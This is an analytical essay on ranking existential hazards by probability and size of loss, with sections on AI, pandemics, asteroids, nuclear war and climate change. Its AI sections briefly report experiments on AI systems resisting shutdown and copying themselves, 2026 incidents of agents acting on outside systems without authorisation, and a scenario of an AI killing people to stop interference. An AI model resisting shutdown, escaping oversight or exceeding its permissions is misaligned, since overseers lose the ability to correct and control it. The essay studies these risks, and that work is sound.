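According to Inside Privacy, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says loss of control might happen if AI systems could evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown. Researchers can test for abilities like these one at a time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites recent experiments on whether systems can copy themselves without help and whether they resist shutdown. It describes the results as evidence about component capabilities, not evidence that current systems can cause a full loss of control. It calls assessing this risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

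These experiments add little to the case that AI could possibly cause an existential catastrophe, which even Richards and colleagues accepted in 2023. They provide more evidence about how it could do so. If a system resists being shut down in a test, that part of the mechanism is supported by experiment as well as argument. But the mechanism needs all its parts, and others may still be missing.

The experiments provide much less evidence about probability. If a system resists shutdown in 10 percent of tests, the chance of losing control of it may not be 10 percent, because the tests may be unlike ordinary use and people may have other ways to stop the system. To estimate that chance, researchers would need to know how often systems behave this way outside tests and how often they would succeed.

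In several incidents outside the laboratory in 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) acted on external computer systems without authorisation. These incidents are also relevant to the mechanism, especially to the RAND team's requirement that AI gain control over physical systems, because people operate many of those systems through computers. The incidents don't show that an agent had the goal of harming humanity, or that one could keep running if the people who maintain its hardware were dead.

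How much the incidents should change someone's estimate of the probability depends on what they expected. Someone who thought agents would always stay within the limits people set should now be more worried, while someone who already expected such incidents has learned less. Neither can estimate the chance of extinction from the number of incidents, because none has come close to an existential catastrophe.

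AI companies also sort their systems by what they could do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers applied stronger safeguards in 2025, some because they couldn't rule out that a new model had crossed a danger threshold. In OpenAI's scheme, a "High" capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a "Critical" one could introduce unprecedented pathways. The "Critical" category resembles the idea that AI belongs on the list if it opens a new route to extinction, except that severe harm falls far short of extinction. Unlike the aviation and nuclear industries, AI companies typically don't set numerical limits on risk in these frameworks. A developer can use one to decide when to add safeguards without estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

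### What a "yes" leaves open

The evidence supports putting advanced AI on a list of potentially existential hazards. The case is stronger if "existential" covers permanent loss of control as well as extinction. People who accept that AI could cause extinction still recommend very different policies.

Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development, because people care a lot about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. The Existential Risk Observatory considers it irresponsible to wait and see. Nielsen doubts that making individual systems safe would be enough, since other people could build systems without the safeguards. He also thinks much of the work on making AI do what people want brings dangerous abilities closer.

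Classifying advanced AI as potentially existential doesn't settle what a government should fund either. Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving surveillance for pandemics. These measures would make particular routes to extinction harder for an attacker to use, whether AI or human. Research on keeping AI under control could help with every route a rogue system might take, including ones nobody has thought of, but it would do little about a nuclear war started by people. The choice between these measures and control research depends on how likely people are to lose control of AI and how much the research would reduce that chance.

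## Comparing risks by probability and size of loss

Three numbers matter when a government chooses between AI control research, pandemic surveillance and asteroid tracking: how likely each hazard is to occur, how likely it is to end in an existential catastrophe if it does occur, and how much would then be lost. Multiplying them gives the expected loss:

expected loss = P(H) × P(C | H) × L

- P(H) is the probability that the hazard occurs in some period, such as this century.
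- P(C | H) is the probability of an existential catastrophe if the hazard occurs.
- L is the size of the loss, for example in lives.

If a hazard can't cause an existential catastrophe, P(C | H) is zero. It can still do harm, so its expected loss is P(H) times the smaller loss it would cause.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a pathogen and a comet would each kill either everyone or nobody, and a wave would kill a million people with no lasting effects. The last column uses Bostrom's cautious figure of 10¹⁶ future lives.

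| Hazard | P(H) | P(C \| H) | Expected loss, people alive now | Expected loss, future lives included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 8 million | 10 trillion |
| Comet | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 | 8 | 10 million |
| Wave | 1 in 10 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

A list of potentially existential hazards would include the pathogen and the comet but not the wave. The list would not show that the pathogen is a million times more likely than the comet to end humanity. The comet is worse than the wave only if extinction would mean the loss of more than 10¹⁴ lives.

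### A limit on natural risk

We can't work out the chance of human extinction from past cases, because there haven't been any. We could add up the risks from known natural hazards, but the list might be incomplete. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) avoids both problems by using how long humanity has survived as evidence.

If humanity faces a constant annual rate μ of extinction from natural causes, its chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). Fossils show that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, which would be much less likely if μ were high than if it were low.

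| Chance of extinction each year | Chance of surviving 200,000 years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | less than 1 in a million |
| 1 in 87,000 | about 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 4 in 5 |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the annual probability of human extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. If we count from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago, it is probably below 1 in 870,000, or about 1 in 8,700 per century. The true probability could be much lower.

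Survivorship bias could make our long record misleading. Only a species that has survived can study its own fossils, so the record might reflect luck rather than a low risk of extinction. To test this, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled how long a species takes to become capable of science. If natural extinction were common, the few species that reached this stage would mostly have done so quickly, and would have only a short record to study. In their simplest model, where the ability arises in a single chance step, the bias changes the limits by no more than a factor of about two, however unlikely the step is.

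The bias could be severe if the ability to do science always took nearly 200,000 years to develop. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because the timing seems to have varied a lot. People in parts of Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

The limits on total natural extinction risk also limit the risk from particular hazards. By one estimate, a volcanic eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happens every 17,000 years. If the annual chance of natural extinction is below 1 in 87,000, the average eruption of this size must have less than a one in five chance of ending humanity.

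Asteroids at least a kilometre across hit the Earth about once every 500,000 years, which suggests a 1 in 5,000 chance per century. But astronomers have identified the paths of 95 percent of them and now know that most will miss, so the estimated risk for the coming century is lower. *Extinction of the human species* cites Ord's estimate of 1 in 120,000.

The survival record can't set an upper limit on the probability of risks our ancestors didn't face, such as nuclear war or advanced AI. It can also mislead us about natural hazards that have become more dangerous. For example, a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack, and air travel can spread a disease that would once have stayed local. But we can still use the limits to check claims about these hazards. Anyone who thinks a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year must believe that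 modern conditions have made natural disease at least 14 times more dangerous, and perhaps more than 870 times.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones. They start from President Kennedy's guess that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was at least one in three. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the chance of extinction that year was about 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit on natural risk. This is weak evidence, because Kennedy was guessing and the one in a thousand is an assumption.

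### Estimates from 2020 to 2026

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the chance that each hazard would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. The numbers are his own judgements after reviewing the evidence, and he said each could easily be three times too high or too low. Two years later, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated the chance of extinction by 2100. The table compares Ord's estimates with the superforecasters' medians, as reported by Hadshar. A dash means she gives no separate figure.

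| Hazard | Ord, existential catastrophe | Superforecasters, extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 10 | 1 in 260 |
| Engineered pathogens | 1 in 30 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | – |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 56,000 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Asteroids and comets alone | 1 in 1,000,000 | – |
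| All causes | 1 in 6 | 1 in 100 |

Ord's total also includes a 1 in 30 chance of catastrophe from unforeseen human-made dangers. His estimates would be somewhat higher even if everyone agreed about the hazards, because he also counts permanent collapse and dystopia and looks about 20 years further ahead. These differences in scope are unlikely to explain most of the gap for engineered pathogens, where his estimate is over 300 times higher.

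AI ranks first in both columns, but the order below it differs. Ord considers engineered pathogens 33 times more dangerous than nuclear war, while the superforecasters consider nuclear war about seven times more dangerous. Even a government that wanted only a ranking would therefore have to decide which estimates to trust.

The ranking also depends on whether we count all large disasters or only extinction. The superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4 percent chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and AI about 2 percent, but they thought AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

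The tournament's AI experts gave a median of 3 percent for extinction from AI, eight times the superforecasters' figure. One explanation is that the experts expected advanced AI sooner, so in a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk on the assumption that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 to 1 percent and the experts' from 2 to 6 percent. The two groups still disagreed by a factor of six about the risk if such AI arrived.

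The medians also leave out most of the disagreement among forecasters. According to a comment on the online post *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, the middle 90 percent of forecasts of extinction from AI ranged from about 1 in a million to 37 percent.

It is hard to tell which forecasters to trust. Those who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of extinction from AI, with medians of 0.24 percent for experts and 0.088 percent for superforecasters. Their lower estimates might reflect better judgement, but the expert median comes from only five people. The superforecasters' advantage in predicting answers came from predicting one another, which may have been easier because they are a small group who often discuss forecasts together. In the Forecasting Research Institute's later check on near-term questions, experts and superforecasters did about equally well, so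 that didn't show which group to trust either.

Surveys of opinion vary at least as much. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people attending a Harvard event a similar question, and their mean answer beforehand was 50.5 percent. Their answer may have been higher because they had chosen to attend, because the question added the word "unimpeded", or because AI had advanced in the two or more years between the surveys, but nobody can tell how much each factor contributed.

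*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the probability of catastrophe from AI, from below 0.01 percent for Yann LeCun to 99.9 percent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some of these people mean extinction and others mean permanent loss of control, so their numbers aren't strictly comparable, but no difference in definition could explain a gap that large.

The tournament's forecasts date from October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release, so they are now mainly of historical interest. In a survey in May and June 2026, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts and superforecasters thought a major AI-driven harm event was more likely than not by 2050. Such an event could fall far short of extinction, so this result doesn't replace the 2022 extinction estimates.

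### Objections to using such numbers

One could accept the formula but doubt that these probabilities are good enough to use in it. In *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, Rowe and Beard (2018) examine the main methods of estimating them and find problems with each.

- **Counting past events.** A disaster with a 0.4 percent chance each year will probably not appear in a century of records. Including near misses helps, but someone then has to decide what counts as one.
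- **Modelling the steps to a catastrophe.** This can show which step matters most, but the model may omit an important cause, and the probability of each step still has to come from somewhere.
- **Asking experts.** Combining many opinions can cancel out individual errors, but not biases that the experts share.

Some published estimates weren't meant to be accurate. Rowe and Beard report that Martin Hellman deliberately understated the chance of nuclear war because he thought more people would take a lower number seriously. The economist Nicholas Stern chose a probability of extinction to justify the highest rate he thought defensible for discounting the welfare of future people. These numbers would mislead anyone who used them to compare hazards.

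Cremer and Kemp object that putting a number on a personal judgement makes it look scientific. Journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's one in six as the chance of extinction, although it covers other catastrophes too. Cremer and Kemp also argue that expected value is least reliable when probabilities are low and information is poor, which is usually the case with existential risk.

One reply is that many decisions don't require an accurate probability. Rowe and Beard point out that an insurer needs one, but a government setting priorities may only need to know which of two disasters is more likely. Even if the pathogen's probability in the invented example were a thousand times too high, the pathogen would still be a thousand times more likely than the comet to end humanity. This kind of ranking works only when the gap between the two probabilities is larger than the uncertainty about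 them. We can't use it to decide whether engineered pathogens are more dangerous than nuclear war, since Ord and the superforecasters disagree about which ranks higher.

A range can represent uncertainty more honestly than a single number. Rowe and Beard cite an estimate, with 90 percent confidence, that the annual chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is between 0.001 and 7 percent. They think a risk that could be as high as 7 percent a year deserves policymakers' attention until someone can rule that out, though some policymakers might ignore such a wide range because it seems to show that nobody knows anything.

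*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that we often have to choose before good probabilities are available. Engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large set of trials, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. Doing nothing about a hazard is also a choice, and it makes sense only if the risk is small or nothing useful can be done. I think this is right, but it shows only that we can't avoid rough judgements, not that any particular estimate is good. Cremer and Kemp could accept this argument and still ask people to show how much their conclusions would change with different estimates.

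### When the argument itself may be wrong

A very low probability raises another problem. Suppose a scientific report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is really the chance of catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*. If A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(C) = P(C | A) × P(A) + P(C | not A) × P(not A)

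In their example, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The first part of the formula is then about one in a billion, and the second is one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospitals get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. A risk estimate also needs the general theory, the model built from it and the calculations to all be good enough. If their chances of being good enough are 99.9, 99 and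 99.9 percent, the argument has about a 1.2 percent chance of failing.

Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence by itself. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the physics is wrong, and a 1 in a billion chance of disaster if it is, the probability of disaster is about 10⁻¹², which is 10²⁸ times higher than 10⁻⁴⁰.

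Ord and colleagues argue that a flawed argument for an extremely low risk estimate is more likely to have understated the risk than overstated it, because nearly any alternative estimate is higher. Allowing for error would likewise lower an estimate close to 100 percent. For estimates in between, such as a 10 percent risk from AI, a small chance of error makes little difference.

More seriously, nobody knows how likely the disaster would be if the argument were wrong. If we replace one in a billion with one in a million in the collider example, the total becomes a thousand times higher, and we have no evidence for either number. The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. For example, cosmic rays often collide at much higher energies than particles in a collider, and these collisions haven't destroyed anything. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand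 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

The same caution applies to a "no" on a list of potentially existential hazards. The argument that a landslide tsunami wouldn't cause human extinction might contain a mistake, so the probability isn't exactly zero. But the argument rests on several independent reasons, including how quickly the waves fade and how many people live on high ground, so an error about one would leave the others intact.

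### Tiny probabilities with vast stakes

If the stakes are large enough, even a tiny probability can dominate an expected-value calculation. The standard illustration is "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger claims to be a wizard and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. Pascal doesn't believe him, but he can't be certain that the stranger is lying. If he decides by multiplying the probability that the offer is real by the size of the reward, he may have to hand over the wallet.

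Cremer and Kemp think calculations about existential risk have the same problem. They describe an argument by Bostrom that gives a 1 percent chance to a future with 10⁵⁴ people, or 10⁵² people in expectation. Multiplying that number by even Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰ gives an expected loss of a trillion lives. A government that accepted this calculation would consider stopping the collider more important than saving everyone now alive.

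*Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that this problem doesn't arise for AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. Cremer and Kemp answer that this reply covers only AI, and only if we trust the estimates. It doesn't tell us what to do about hazards that are extremely unlikely.

Another reply is that larger promises deserve less belief. If the wizard promises ten times as many happy days, Pascal can reasonably consider the promise less than a tenth as likely to be true, so raising the offer makes it less attractive. This reply works fairly well against a stranger who can name any number. It is less convincing for a hazard whose probability we estimate from physical evidence, because a larger possible future doesn't make an asteroid less likely to hit us.

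Cremer and Kemp suggest ignoring hazards that fail a simple threshold or plausibility test. This would prevent spending on far-fetched scenarios, but people could get a hazard under a probability threshold by dividing it into small enough parts. Some philosophers instead accept that tiny chances of vast outcomes should sometimes decide what we do. None of these answers has won general agreement.

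Vast stakes cause problems mainly when we compare existential risks with ordinary goods, such as saving people from malaria. They cause less trouble when we compare existential hazards with each other, because extinction would destroy the same future whether a collider or a pathogen caused it. A hazard with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ is therefore a lower priority than one with a probability of 1 in 1,000, unless it is astronomically cheaper to prevent.

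### Why high background risk lowers the stakes

The loss from extinction depends on how long humanity would otherwise have lasted. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses this to challenge people who believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. He starts with a model in which every century is worth v, the risk of extinction is r in every century, and nothing has value after extinction. The expected value of the future is then:

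v × (1 − r) / r

The future is worth four centuries if r is 20 percent and 999 centuries if r is 0.1 percent. People who think the risk is higher should therefore expect a catastrophe to destroy less future value.

Suppose we reduce this century's risk, r, by a fraction f, without affecting later centuries. This raises our chance of surviving the century by f × r. If we survive, we get this century and a chance at later ones, which together are worth v / r, where v is the value of one century. The gain is therefore f × r × v / r = f × v. Halving the risk is worth half a century's value, whether the risk is 20 percent or 2 percent. Reducing it by one percentage point is worth a twentieth of a century's value when the risk is 20 percent and half a century's value when it is 2 percent.

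The effect remains even if later centuries are better. If the value of a century grows steadily, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half of the present century when r is 20 percent and 50 times the present century when r is 0.2 percent. In the simple model with r at 20 percent, even reducing the risk by a tenth in *every* century is worth only five-ninths of a century.

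The result is very different if the risk is high now but will soon fall, which Thorstad calls the "time of perils" hypothesis. Suppose the risk is 20 percent this century and next, and 0.01 percent in every later century. Surviving this century is then worth about 8,000 centuries, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stayed at 20 percent. Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall this way. Supporters think humanity could learn to manage dangerous technology, but the risk would have to become very low and stay low for a very long time.

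Thorstad's argument doesn't change how hazards that might cause extinction this century rank against each other, because it lowers the estimated loss from each by the same proportion. But it can move all of them below disasters that would kill many people without threatening humanity's survival.

### What people can do and at what cost

To decide what to fund, a government needs to compare how much each project would lower the expected loss per dollar. Even a perfect ranking of risks isn't enough, because spending on a large risk is a poor use of money if nobody can reduce it, while a small risk may be worth reducing if the remedy is cheap.

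Two hypothetical projects could reduce the expected losses from the invented pathogen and wave. A billion dollars spent on laboratory safety would lower the pathogen's expected loss by 1 percent. Ten million dollars spent on warning systems would halve the expected loss from the wave.

- Counting only people alive now, laboratory safety saves 80 lives per million dollars in expectation, and the warning system saves 5,000.
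- With 10¹⁶ future lives included, laboratory safety saves 100 million lives per million dollars, and the warning system still saves 5,000.

By the first count, the pathogen is 80 times worse than the wave, but money is better spent on protecting against the wave. The second count makes the pathogen the better priority, so the choice depends on both the cost and the value of the future.

The amount already spent matters too, since the cheapest opportunities are usually funded first. Hadshar reports that when the tournament's participants divided an extra $10,000 among risks, both superforecasters and experts gave the largest share to AI. When they divided $50 billion in a world where nobody was spending on catastrophic risks, the superforecasters, in their answers after the tournament, gave the most to nuclear war and the second most to AI. They may have thought that AI was less dangerous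 overall than nuclear war but received too little money.

### When a yes/no screen gives the same ranking

Sorting hazards only by whether they could cause extinction places all those that could above all those that couldn't. This order agrees with the expected-loss calculation if every hazard in the first group has a larger expected loss than every hazard in the second, but it doesn't rank the hazards within either group. Rowe and Beard notice the same problem with ranking risks by their worst outcome, since all extinctions of humanity are presumably equally bad.

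The value of the future can by itself determine whether the two methods agree. One example compares asteroids, using Ord's estimate of 1 in a million, with ordinary tsunamis, assuming one per century that kills 200,000 people, about as many as the Boxing Day tsunami. The middle row uses Thorstad's simple model with a constant risk of one in six and about 10 billion lives per century.

| Lives lost in an extinction | Expected loss from asteroids | Larger than from tsunamis? |
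|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, everyone alive now | 8,000 | no |
| 60 billion, if risk stays at one in six per century | 60,000 | no |
| 10¹⁶, Bostrom's cautious figure | 10 billion | yes |

The screen puts asteroids first in all three cases, but the calculation does so only in the last.

Someone who accepts the figure of 10¹⁶ lives can work out when the screen is safe to use. Suppose the worst disaster on the "no" list is certain to kill a billion people. A hazard has a larger expected loss than that if its chance of causing extinction is above 1 in 10 million. Asteroids, at 1 in a million, would be above this threshold, but the invented comet, at 1 in a billion, would be below it. For someone who counts only people alive now, the chance would have to be above 1 in 8, and none of the individual hazards in Ord's table reaches that level.

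## Hazards that contribute without killing everyone

In the hypothetical comparison of a pathogen, a comet and a wave, the wave had no chance of causing an existential catastrophe, because it killed a million people and had no lasting effects. Real disasters usually have lasting effects. They use up money and food stores, weaken governments and sometimes start wars, and any of these could make it easier for something else to wipe out humanity.

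In the online essay *Existential Risk is a single category*, Harth argues that phrases like "existential risk from nuclear war" hide how a hazard can contribute to an existential catastrophe without killing everyone itself. Existential risk is the probability of certain outcomes, and Bostrom's definition of those outcomes doesn't mention their causes. Suppose a nuclear war leads to a partial collapse of civilisation, and an extremist group then kills everyone with an engineered virus. Harth thinks the question of whether this was existential risk from nuclear weapons or from bioterrorism has no definite answer and doesn't matter. Someone trying to prevent such an outcome needs to know how much each factor adds to the total risk.

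Harth would ask how much climate change contributes to existential risk, rather than whether it is one. Asking only whether it contributes has the same problem as asking whether a hazard could possibly cause extinction, since even a car theft might contribute a little. How much they contribute could be very different. It also doesn't matter how indirect the effect is. An extra one in a thousand chance of extinction is equally bad whether it comes directly or through five other events, so what people sometimes call "second-order" existential risks aren't a separate kind of thing.

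### Three stages on the way to extinction

To estimate a contribution, we need some idea of where a hazard could make a difference. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), divide the route to extinction into three stages, each with its own defence:

1. A catastrophe starts. *Prevention* can stop this, for example by deflecting an asteroid.
2. It grows into a global catastrophe. *Response* can stop this, for example by containing an epidemic early.
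3. It kills everyone, or leaves survivors who eventually die out. *Resilience* can stop this, for example through food stores and isolated communities.

Their examples show how differently the defences can fail.

| Example | How it starts | How it becomes global | How it finishes everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid | Natural causes | The impact is enormous from the beginning | Nobody can grow food for years |
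| Engineered pandemic | Terrorists release a virus | It spreads from person to person | People carry it everywhere they live |
| Nuclear war by mistake | A warning system gives a false alarm | A few people can launch huge arsenals | A nuclear winter ruins harvests |
| Nuclear war by escalation | States fight a conventional war | The same | Civilisation never recovers, and a later disaster kills the survivors |
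| Hostile AI agent | Its developers don't foresee what it will do | A sudden improvement makes it very powerful | It deliberately kills people to stop them interfering |

The two nuclear wars need partly different defences, since a better warning system would prevent the first but not the second. The second war also closely resembles Harth's chain. Something other than nuclear weapons kills the last people, but it seems natural to blame the war because an advanced civilisation could easily have avoided the later disaster.

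The last stage stops most catastrophes because people live in so many places. To kill everyone directly, a hazard must be everywhere at once, travel with people, or involve someone or something that is trying to reach them all. Otherwise it has to ruin the survivors' environment or take away an ability they need. But *No Place to Hide?*, a study of how different places would cope with disasters such as nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, cyberattacks and pandemics, found nowhere resilient to all of them. Australia did best, but it would still need international trade and cooperation.

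Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability that a given risk causes extinction as

p = c × g × e

- c is the probability that the catastrophe starts.
- g is the probability that it becomes global if it starts.
- e is the probability that it causes extinction if it becomes global.

With invented values of 10 percent for c, 20 percent for g and 5 percent for e, p is 0.1 percent. Halving any of the three halves p, but cutting one by a single percentage point lowers p to 0.09 percent for c, 0.095 percent for g and 0.08 percent for e. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which probability we can halve most often with the money available. For a large asteroid, g is close to 1 and almost impossible to lower, so they would spend on detection, deflection and food instead. With a large enough budget, they would usually fund all three defences, because the cheapest improvements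 to any one of them soon run out.

### Risk factors

Some hazards, which Ord calls risk factors, matter mainly because they weaken our defences against other hazards. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020), an interview, describes them as things that can't kill us directly but can do so indirectly. A hazard can be both a direct threat and a risk factor. For example, an all-out nuclear war might kill everyone, or leave the survivors unable to deal with the next pandemic.

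A regional war is a simpler case. Even if it never spreads, it can make governments less willing to cooperate, which weakens prevention, response and resilience. If it raised c, g and e in the example above by a tenth each, to 11, 22 and 5.5 percent, p would rise by about a third, from 0.1 to 0.133 percent, because the three increases multiply. The same war might increase several risks in this way.

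One disaster can also disable the defence against another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, a collision between two planes on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had sent extra flights to the one where the planes collided, leaving it too crowded to keep taxiing planes off the take-off runway. The collision wouldn't have happened without the attack, even though the attackers weren't involved in it.

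poppinfresh (2022), in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, made an unusually detailed attempt to put numbers on a risk factor. It gives a chance of 0.1 to 1 percent that a war between great powers kills everyone by 2100, and a chance of 1 to 2 percent that such a war leads to an existential disaster of some kind. The second figure includes collapse without recovery, and wars that leave civilisation too weak to survive a later disaster.

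These are a careful amateur's guesses, and poppinfresh expects some of the inputs to change by a factor of ten with more research. The model leaves out international tension that never becomes a war, although this is perhaps the purest example of a risk factor. Tension makes treaties harder to negotiate and leads countries to develop dangerous weapons. But it may also lead them to build better defences, and countries that distrust one another may not all make the same mistake. poppinfresh couldn't tell whether the harmful or the helpful effects were larger.

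Even after a disaster, it can be unclear whether it raised or lowered existential risk. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord says that Covid-19 was not an existential risk but had implications for such risks. It exposed weaknesses in the institutions that manage pandemics, and it showed that a common threat unites people for only a few months. But scientists produced several vaccines within a year, when experts had expected at least two, and people now find it easier to imagine a worldwide disaster. It is hard to say whether Covid-19 made humanity more or less likely to survive the next, worse pandemic.

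### Vulnerability and slow decline

Liu, Lauta and Maas distinguish hazards (what kills us) from vulnerabilities (how we die). They argue that a hazard able to kill everyone is sufficient for an existential catastrophe but not necessary, because a minor shock can bring down a society that is already fragile, as one grain of sand can make a sandcastle collapse. Their argument goes further than adding risk factors to a list of deadly hazards.

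Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how they come about:

- **Existence.** People need a steady supply of food, water and air.
- **Omission.** Nobody has built a defence against asteroids.
- **Negligence.** Farmers around the world grow the same few varieties of staple crops, so one engineered disease could destroy much of the harvest.
- **Intention.** Nuclear powers keep missiles ready to launch on a warning that might be false. They accept some danger of an accident because weapons with no chance of going off wouldn't deter anyone.

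This list's main advantage is that it suggests different remedies. Breeding more varied crops would help against a natural blight or a terrorist attack, without anyone having to predict which will come. People searching for deadly hazards might never think of this remedy, since a shortage of crop varieties doesn't kill anyone by itself. Liu and colleagues also worry that governments will adopt a simple technical fix for one spectacular hazard and believe they have dealt with the problem. Avoiding a nuclear war would achieve little if civilisation collapsed from social strife a few decades later.

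Liu and colleagues support the idea of slow decline with historical research showing that some civilisations collapsed through a long series of interacting problems. This is decent evidence that a society can fall without a spectacular cause, but weaker evidence about extinction, since people survived all of those collapses. Liu and colleagues point out that formerly separate civilisations have merged into one, so a collapse today could spread everywhere. For that to be an existential catastrophe, something else would still have to prevent recovery, and the same is true of Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms from AI. Liu and colleagues think these slower routes may be more likely than the spectacular ones, but they give no estimates.

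People may also leave a vulnerability in place even when they know about it. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government spent billions rebuilding New Orleans, although the city would remain unsafe even with better defences. Its residents had reasons to return unrelated to safety.

### How large a contribution has to be

An example with invented numbers shows why indirect effects can matter more than direct ones. Hazard D has a one in a million chance of causing extinction this century. Hazard F can't cause extinction directly, but if it occurs, it raises the risk from engineered pathogens from 1 to 1.2 percent.

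| Chance that F occurs | Extinction risk that F adds | Compared with D |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1 in 500 | 2,000 times larger |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 5,000 | 200 times larger |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1 in a million | equal |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5 million | 5 times smaller |

A list of hazards that could directly cause extinction would include D and leave out F, even though F is more important than D unless F is very unlikely. F could produce the increase from 1 to 1.2 percent by raising each of c, g and e for the pathogen by only a little over 6 percent.

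The same reasoning matters much less for megatsunamis. Landslide waves fade before they can cause a global catastrophe, so g is practically zero. Megatsunamis could still make other hazards more dangerous. The 2011 tsunami in Japan, which was not a megatsunami, triggered the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear disaster. But a wave in an Alaskan fjord has no obvious effect on wars, pandemics or AI.

The collapse of a volcanic island is a better candidate. Suppose its waves would wreck ports on both sides of the Atlantic and, generously, that the disruption would raise the risk from pathogens as much as F does. If the collapse has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening this century, it adds 1 in 5 million to the risk of extinction (last row of the table). That isn't zero, but an organisation that studies only extinction could reasonably work on something else.

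### Climate change

Climate change is the hardest case, because its direct effects probably can't kill everyone but its indirect effects might be large. Ord looked for a direct mechanism, and first considered whether the oceans could boil away, as they may have done on Venus. He found good evidence that no amount of carbon dioxide could cause this, but was less sure that it couldn't cause a milder version with about 40°C of warming. He also considered the carbon in permafrost and in methane-rich ice under the sea. Each store holds more carbon than people have emitted so far, although scientists don't expect either to release all of it, except perhaps over many centuries.

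Ord also looked at models with up to 20°C of warming. He said that most people might die, but coasts and high plateaus would stay cooler, and large areas would still be habitable. He told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no effect that could plausibly cause extinction or an irrevocable collapse.

Ord nevertheless put the risk of an existential catastrophe from climate change at about 1 in 1,000 over the century, mainly because the models might be missing something. People had nuclear weapons for almost 40 years before scientists thought of nuclear winter, and he thinks those who worried about extinction before then were not foolish. So climate change counts as potentially existential if the test is a probability above one in a million, but not if the test requires a known mechanism.

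The direct risk from climate change now looks lower. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reports that emissions are following a path well below the worst scenario. Scientists have also narrowed their likely range for the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Ord says that people reduced the danger by emitting less than they otherwise would have, while the narrower range only showed that extreme warming had always been less likely than scientists thought.

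Climate change might also increase other risks. Failed harvests and flooded cities might lead to wars, or leave governments too poor and too busy to regulate dangerous technology. Nobody has measured this effect, but we can calculate how much a given increase would add. Ord's 2020 estimate for all existential risks was 1 in 6. If climate change made the other risks a hundredth larger, it would add about 1 in 600, which is more than his estimate for the direct risk. Using the superforecasters' estimate of a 1 in 100 chance of extinction from all causes, the same proportional increase would add only 1 in 10,000. People who think the world is already very dangerous therefore have more reason to worry about the indirect effects of climate change.

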